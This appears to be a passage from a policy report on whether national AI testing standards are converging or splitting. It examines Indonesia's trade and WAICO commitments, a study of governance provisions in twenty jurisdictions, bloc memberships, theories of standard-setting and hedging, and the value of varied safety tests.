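Airlangga's explanation of why the schemes are compatible is less convincing. He said that WAICO treats AI as a tool while Pax Silica promotes broader digital development, but Pax Silica covers AI as well as chips and minerals. When he spoke, no country belonged to both. In Southeast Asia, Singapore and the Philippines had joined Pax Silica, and Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar had signed the WAICO agreement. Because Indonesia had not joined Pax Silica, it did not yet know whether Washington would accept a member of both.

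Indonesia's approach to the details of testing looks much less coordinated. In February, its negotiators promised to accept the FDA's judgment on American medical devices. In July, health officials were still working out which institution decides what makers of medical AI have to prove. A government with a plan for AI testing would have settled that question before promising part of the answer to a trading partner. Trade officials were bargaining over tariffs on billions of dollars of exports and probably gave little thought to software that reads X-rays.

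The evidence therefore suggests that Indonesia has a deliberate policy on partners but not on testing. Membership of WAICO keeps cooperation with China possible while committing Indonesia to almost nothing on standards. The American agreement would rule out some choices once it takes effect, and Indonesia has no comparable promise from China, or rule of its own, to balance it. To keep its options open on testing, Indonesia would need a rule that accepts sound evidence from any country but reserves a few local checks, and it would need to agree those checks with the United States before ratifying the agreement.

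Time is short because the first results of July's health workshop are due around April 2027, and the trade agreement could be in force by then.

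## Judging whether countries are converging or splitting

Singapore writes its own tests, Japan imports international standards, and Indonesia has joined a Chinese-led organisation while promising to accept many American approvals. These choices could be evidence that AI standards are converging or that they are splitting. Both could be true at different levels, because governments that use the same terms may still refuse each other's test results.

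### One sign for each layer

An observer can get a clearer answer by choosing two countries and one product, such as an AI assistant that drafts radiologists' reports, and asking one question about each layer. The evidence should be something a regulator, laboratory or seller has done, such as approving the assistant without repeating a foreign test. A signed declaration is only a reason to look for such actions. The observer should ask the same questions again a year later, because convergence is a change and one set of answers can't show it.

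The most detailed evidence on vocabulary, pass marks and access comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the rules of governments outside the United States and China.

| Layer | Question to ask | Answer in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Do both countries' rules put the same model in the same class? | Often not; even the EU and South Korea, which both count computing power, use different thresholds |
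| Management systems | Does one certificate satisfy buyers and regulators in both countries? | Partly; ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clauses everywhere, but EU law favours EN 18286 |
| Test methods | Do laboratories in both countries get the same score for the same model, allowing for chance? | Sometimes, among the few institutes that have compared their software |
| Pass marks | Do both countries' rules state the same number? | Few rules outside China state any number |
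| Acceptance of results | Can a seller enter the second country without repeating the first country's test? | Yes inside the EU and for some medical devices; no general arrangement covers AI |
| Access to the model | Can public testers examine the model without the developer's consent? | In the EU, by law; elsewhere testers mostly depend on agreements with developers |

Shared vocabulary is weak evidence that countries are converging. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. South Korea sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and adds conditions on how advanced the model is and how severe its effects could be. A developer whose model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would therefore have the EU's extra duties but not South Korea's.

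If two countries both require "safety testing" but neither sets a pass mark, their matching wording is not evidence that they agree on one. Their regulators could reach opposite decisions on the same report.

Countries also don't move through the layers in a fixed order. Singapore and the United States have mapped their frameworks to each other since 2023 without accepting each other's results. Indonesia would have to accept American approvals of medical devices once its trade agreement takes effect, although the two countries share no method for testing diagnostic software. Observers should therefore check whether acceptance is mutual, because one-way acceptance may reflect how much one country needs the other's market rather than how far their standards have converged.

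### What twenty jurisdictions have written

Schwab and colleagues examined which duties governments had written for general-purpose AI. They chose jurisdictions with no frontier developer, defined as a company that had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. France and Canada qualified because their leading developers, Mistral and Cohere, fall below that threshold. The sample covers nineteen national or similar governments and the European Union, across nine regions. The team chose them partly by which languages it could read, so the sample is not random. It includes Singapore and Japan but not Indonesia, Malaysia or Vietnam, and its only WAICO members are Brazil, Kenya and South Africa.

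Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's official sources for documents that define general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or that address risks specific to it. They recorded each relevant section under one or more of four headings: assessment of systemic risk, evaluation, prohibitions and their monitoring, and reporting of serious incidents. An AI model, Claude Opus, helped extract about four in five records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. When a complete search found nothing under a heading, the team recorded that, so readers can distinguish it from a heading that was not fully searched.

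The result was 101 documents with 382 provisions, plus 205 recorded absences. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions under at least three headings, which looks like convergence, but only 85 provisions (22%) are binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of those, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

Provisions on evaluation are also common but rarely binding. Schwab and colleagues found 136, of which six are binding. In 90 of the 136, the organisation can or must assess itself, and only 30 allow or require an independent assessor. Most name a type of test without saying what result would count as passing. Schwab and colleagues write in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but their findings include such a duty in South Korea's AI act, which brings the total to two.

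Definitions are also loose. Seventeen jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or something like it, but fifteen of them just describe the technology or the content it produces. Only the EU and South Korea add a measurable threshold. Fifteen of the twenty binding documents never define the class of AI they cover.

These counts measure documents rather than conduct, and one long law can produce more provisions than a short, strict one. The framework also draws on the EU's AI Act, which partly explains why the EU looks the most complete. A provision's legal status can understate its effect. None of Japan's 25 provisions is binding law, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan's 2026 procurement guideline applies only to companies that sell to the government, but it makes checks before a system's release and again after a major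 model update a condition of that business.

Even with these limits, the study gives good reason to doubt that similar headings mean similar rules. It has no counts for the management layer and does not cover whether governments accept foreign results, so it is not evidence for or against the answers in those two rows of the table.

### Who belongs to what

Many discussions of blocs start with membership counts because counting is quicker than reading rules. Membership lists change, so each count needs a date. UK AISI still named ten members of the International Network in July 2026. WAICO grew after its July ceremony. Dominica signed on the 30th, and Georgia and Tanzania joined five other late signatories on the 31st, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong (2026). That brought the total to 37. The financial news outlet Yicai (2026) reported that Chinese officials were counting 38 founding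 members by early November, but did not name the addition. Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, reported on 9 November that China had become the first country to ratify the agreement, which needs two more ratifications to take effect.

The September Call and the Paris Declaration are also open to new signatures, and the Call may already have gained some. The table uses the lists of signatories that the President of Finland published on 21 September and the Dutch government published on 10 November, and the 37 WAICO members that SESEC names.

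| Lists | Governments |
|---|---|
| Network, WAICO and Call | Kenya |
| Network, Call and Paris | Canada |
| Network and Call | Australia, European Union, Singapore |
| Network and Paris | France, Japan, United Kingdom |
| WAICO and Call | Kazakhstan, South Africa |
| Call and Paris | Bahrain, Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
| Network only | South Korea, United States |
| WAICO only | Algeria, Belarus, Brazil, Brunei, Cambodia, Cameroon, China, Congo (Brazzaville), Cuba, Dominica, Ethiopia, Georgia, Indonesia, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Lesotho, Malaysia, Mozambique, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Senegal, Serbia, Sudan, Tajikistan, Tanzania, Togo, Uzbekistan, Venezuela, Vietnam, Zambia |
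| Call only | Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Paris only | Sierra Leone |

The table contains 61 governments, counting the EU as one, and 14 of them are on more than one list. The Network, the Call and the Paris Declaration overlap a good deal, since eight of the Network's ten members have signed one or both of the autumn texts. WAICO overlaps little with the other lists, since 34 of its 37 named members are on no other list. No list includes both the United States and China, and India is on none of them.

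Kenya is the only country that belongs to one of these organisations with the United States and to another with China. It belongs to all three, so joining one does not yet prevent a government from joining another. Kazakhstan and South Africa likewise belong to WAICO and signed the Call, which asks for independent evaluation and common standards. None of the texts requires them to use a particular test, so they have not had to choose.

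The overlaps also show that membership is a poor guide to domestic rules. Schwab and colleagues found no binding Kenyan provisions on general-purpose AI, though Kenya's parliament is considering a bill that would place duties on developers and create an AI commissioner. In South Africa they found nothing that met their criteria, because the government had withdrawn its draft AI policy in April 2026. Both governments have made international commitments on AI safety but do not yet have the domestic rules to carry them out.

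A better sign of a split would be two groups requiring their members to use different tests, and WAICO has not set such a requirement. Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning agency, told reporters in November that China would work with other countries to align governance rules and technical standards, according to Yicai. He also encouraged countries to build AI systems that suit their own cultures and needs. If WAICO puts that kind of local variation first, its members' tests could differ from one another as much as from American ones.

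### The gains from matching, and the pull of Brussels

Scholars have several explanations for why countries adopt common standards or keep their own, and the records of Singapore, Japan and Indonesia provide a rough test of each. Three countries are too few to show which explanation is right, but they can show where one fits poorly.

The first explanation is a coordination game, in which countries adopt the same standard because each gains more from sharing one than from keeping the one it prefers. If so, Singapore should converge fastest because it depends most on trade, Japan should follow to help its exporters, and Indonesia should take longer because it has a large home market.

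Japan's translated management standards fit the prediction. Singapore's record is mixed, because it wrote its own tests and then built crosswalks to other countries' frameworks. The assumption that matching outweighs local fit is weak for tests, since the main drawback of differing is repeated testing. Indonesia is slower, as predicted, but its health ministry is still working out which agency is in charge and would be slow whatever the gains from matching. The explanation fits management standards and protocols that connect AI agents better than it fits safety tests.

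The law professor Anu Bradford offers a different route to common rules in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She argues that the EU can set rules for the world without anyone else's agreement if five conditions hold:

- Its market is too valuable for companies to leave.
- Its regulators have the capacity to enforce the rules.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
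- Companies find it cheaper to make one version of a product for every country than to make several.

Companies then follow the European rule everywhere. Some also ask their own governments to adopt it, so that local competitors face the same costs.

For AI, the market and the patients are certainly there, and the AI Act is strict on paper. Enforcement is less certain because the EU is still hiring staff to examine models. The last condition is the most disputed, and Schwab and colleagues present both sides. Christoph argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply full documentation only in Europe, because extra paperwork costs little compared with building the model. Iradukunda argues the opposite about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, because it requires safety measures in the model itself, which would be expensive to vary by country.

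Both arguments can hold, but for different products. The maker of an X-ray program could easily prepare detailed documentation for German regulators and a shorter file for Indonesian ones. A developer that trains its model to refuse to help with biological weapons would have little reason to remove that training for other countries.

If Bradford is right, Singaporean and Japanese companies selling in Europe will adopt European practice at home, and their governments may follow. Indonesia has fewer companies selling AI in Europe, so it should feel the effect mostly through foreign products. None of the three has copied the AI Act. Schwab and colleagues found that the Act's idea of a "high-risk" system has spread further than its rules for general-purpose models, which no other jurisdiction in their sample has adopted by name. One expert described the Chilean government's revised bill as closely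 modelled on the EU law, but the bill has stalled. This record counts against the Brussels effect, but it is early evidence because the EU's high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027.

### Great powers and domestic institutions

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that the great powers, meaning the governments of the largest markets, decide whether common rules work. Other countries adjust because they need access to those markets. A great power prefers rules close to its own because changing domestic practice is expensive and politically difficult. If the great powers agree, they can bring most others along, using whichever international body suits them. If they disagree, the likely results are rival standards or "sham" standards, which governments sign but do not enforce.

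Drezner had the United States and the EU in mind. If China is added, his argument implies that rival AI tests will emerge wherever the three disagree, and that meetings without them will produce weak results. It also implies that Japan will end up close to the United States, its ally, that Singapore will try to keep access to all the large markets, and that Indonesia will attract offers from both Washington and Beijing.

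The record fits the theory on many points. American and Chinese plans for testing models both include political content, Japan's institute works with CAISI, and Indonesia signed with both powers within five months. The theory fits management standards less well, since American, Chinese and European experts produced ISO/IEC 42001 together despite their rivalry. They may have agreed because the standard requires little, which would make it close to a sham standard, but companies do pay independent auditors to check their compliance with it.

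The Paris Declaration is a fair test of Drezner's theory. Neither the United States nor China signed it, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. If its signatories produce a common evaluation framework and those companies use it, governments outside the great powers will have achieved something that, according to the theory, they rarely can. If the framework never appears, or developers ignore it, the theory will have held.

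Domestic institutions provide another explanation. In *Setting International Standards* (2003), Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe argued that international bodies such as ISO favour countries whose own standards systems resemble theirs, an argument that also underlies their later survey of companies. Countries whose systems differ have less influence on a standard and pay more to adapt to it, so they have more reason to keep their own practice.

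Japan matches this well, with a national standards system that adopts ISO texts almost word for word. Singapore's small, well-connected agencies should also find adoption easy, so the most likely reason it built its own tests is the shortage of international ones. Indonesia has a single standards agency, BSN, which should help it in ISO. But responsibility for medical AI is split among five other institutions, and BSN cannot present a national position that they have not agreed on.

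Schwab and colleagues found 144 public bodies working on general-purpose AI, 113 of which existed before they took up AI. Duties tend to apply to whichever companies those bodies already supervised. In South Korea, for example, the only provision on reporting serious AI incidents is in guidelines for financial companies, so it covers a bank's faulty AI assistant but not a hospital's. Governments can therefore end up with different rules without disagreeing about AI, because different regulators moved first. Schwab and colleagues call this a hypothesis, since they studied documents and did not trace how officials made each decision.

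Indonesia's trade agreement with the United States is hard to explain by institutional fit. American approval would replace part of the Indonesian health ministry's judgment, whether or not that suited the country's institutions, because the United States could offer lower tariffs in exchange.

### Hedging

Cheng-Chwee Kuik's *The Essence of Hedging* (2008) develops an account of hedging by comparing how Malaysia and Singapore responded to China's rise. A smaller state often cannot tell which great power will prevail or how it will behave, and a wrong choice could do serious harm. The state therefore adopts policies that work against one another, such as trading more with one power while keeping security ties with its rival, so that each policy limits the damage if the other fails.

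*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI, calling capable countries between the United States and China "technological swing states". Tran argues that regulators rely on audits, certificates and disclosure because it is hard to explain why a large model gave a particular answer, even with full access to its internals. This gives influence to whoever runs trusted checks. Washington and Beijing cannot easily verify each other's claims, so a third country that both trust could do some of the verification.

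Tran describes three ways to use this position. South Korea delays because it depends on both powers. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, and it obtained American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories with American equipment. Singapore chooses partners issue by issue. India tries to change the terms of debate, as when it used its 2023 G20 presidency to put more emphasis on development.

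Hedging theory predicts that Indonesia will keep ties with both powers, Singapore will spread its partnerships, and Japan, as an American ally, will hedge least. All three predictions hold for membership. They hold less well for tests and suppliers, because Singapore's company agreements are all with American firms and Indonesia has made detailed promises only to the United States.

Tran's claim that Singapore's certificates gain authority across the region also goes beyond the evidence. Singapore began accrediting AI testers only in October 2026, and no foreign regulator has to recognise the accreditation. Tran sensibly does not claim that the three countries planned their strategies, but this makes the theory harder to test, because nearly any mixture of partners can look like hedging after the fact. A stricter version would specify in advance what a hedging country should refuse, such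 as the kind of clause Indonesia accepted, which lets one power end a deal if the country makes an agreement with the other.

How much countries can hedge also depends on how freely the great powers sell their AI. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) distinguishes three situations. If both powers restrict their best models to trusted partners, a middle power has to pick one and prove it can prevent leaks. If both mainly want sales, it can buy from either as long as it has something to sell in return. If the United States restricts access while China sells freely, it must choose between an expensive place near the frontier and cheaper technology that may be some months behind.

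The commentary dates from July 2025, and events since then have been mixed. The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models looks like the first situation, while the American exports programme looks like the second. A country can still hedge on hospital software, which many firms sell, long after it has lost that option for the most capable models.

### Would it matter if the tests stayed different?

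Governments may not need to converge at all. The best argument for keeping different tests is that every test misses some faults, and testers who design their tests separately will probably miss different ones. A dangerous product is then more likely to fail at least one test, whereas a single world test would miss the same faults in every country. Having different tests also allows experiments, such as Singapore's work on agents, that a slow committee might never approve. Faveri and colleagues favour more interoperability but concede part of this. They note that copying existing rules is simple but entrenches those rules, while writing new ones can improve on them.

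Evaluators have made a similar request of companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks frontier developers to bring in several outside organisations with different expertise and to let them publish where their conclusions differ. The letter does not ask countries to keep separate tests, but the same reasoning applies to them.

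The benefit of variety depends on what happens after the tests, which weakens the argument for it. For example, three countries might each have a test that catches 60% of dangerous products, with unrelated blind spots.

| Rule | Dangerous products that get through |
|---|---|
| Each country relies on its own test and shares nothing | 40% in each country |
| A product must pass all three tests | 6% |
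| A product may enter every country after passing any one of the three | 78% |
| A product must pass all three, but they have the same blind spot | 40% |

Variety in tests reduces the danger only if a failure in one country counts in the others. If a company can take its product from laboratory to laboratory until one approves it, having many tests is much worse than having one. Faveri and colleagues cite preventing this kind of shopping as one reason to make rules consistent. Countries that accept one another's passes should therefore also agree to report failures. Otherwise, a company that fails a test in Tokyo can avoid disclosing it in Jakarta.

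The tests may also be less varied than they look. The last row of the table applies if every laboratory uses the same translated questions or the same AI judge. In other cases countries differ because one of them has no test, and that kind of difference doesn't help anyone find problems. For example, Schwab and colleagues found provisions on testing whether people can stop or override a system in only two of their twenty jurisdictions, Australia and India.

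A government could reasonably keep its own test for a hospital's X-ray program and ask its neighbours for their failure reports. Frontier models leave less room for local choice, because a developer can release a model from the country with the weakest rules and its effects can reach everyone. The most important failures, such as the same fault in several companies' models, may also be too spread out for one country to notice. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the twenty jurisdictions had a body responsible for combining such reports.
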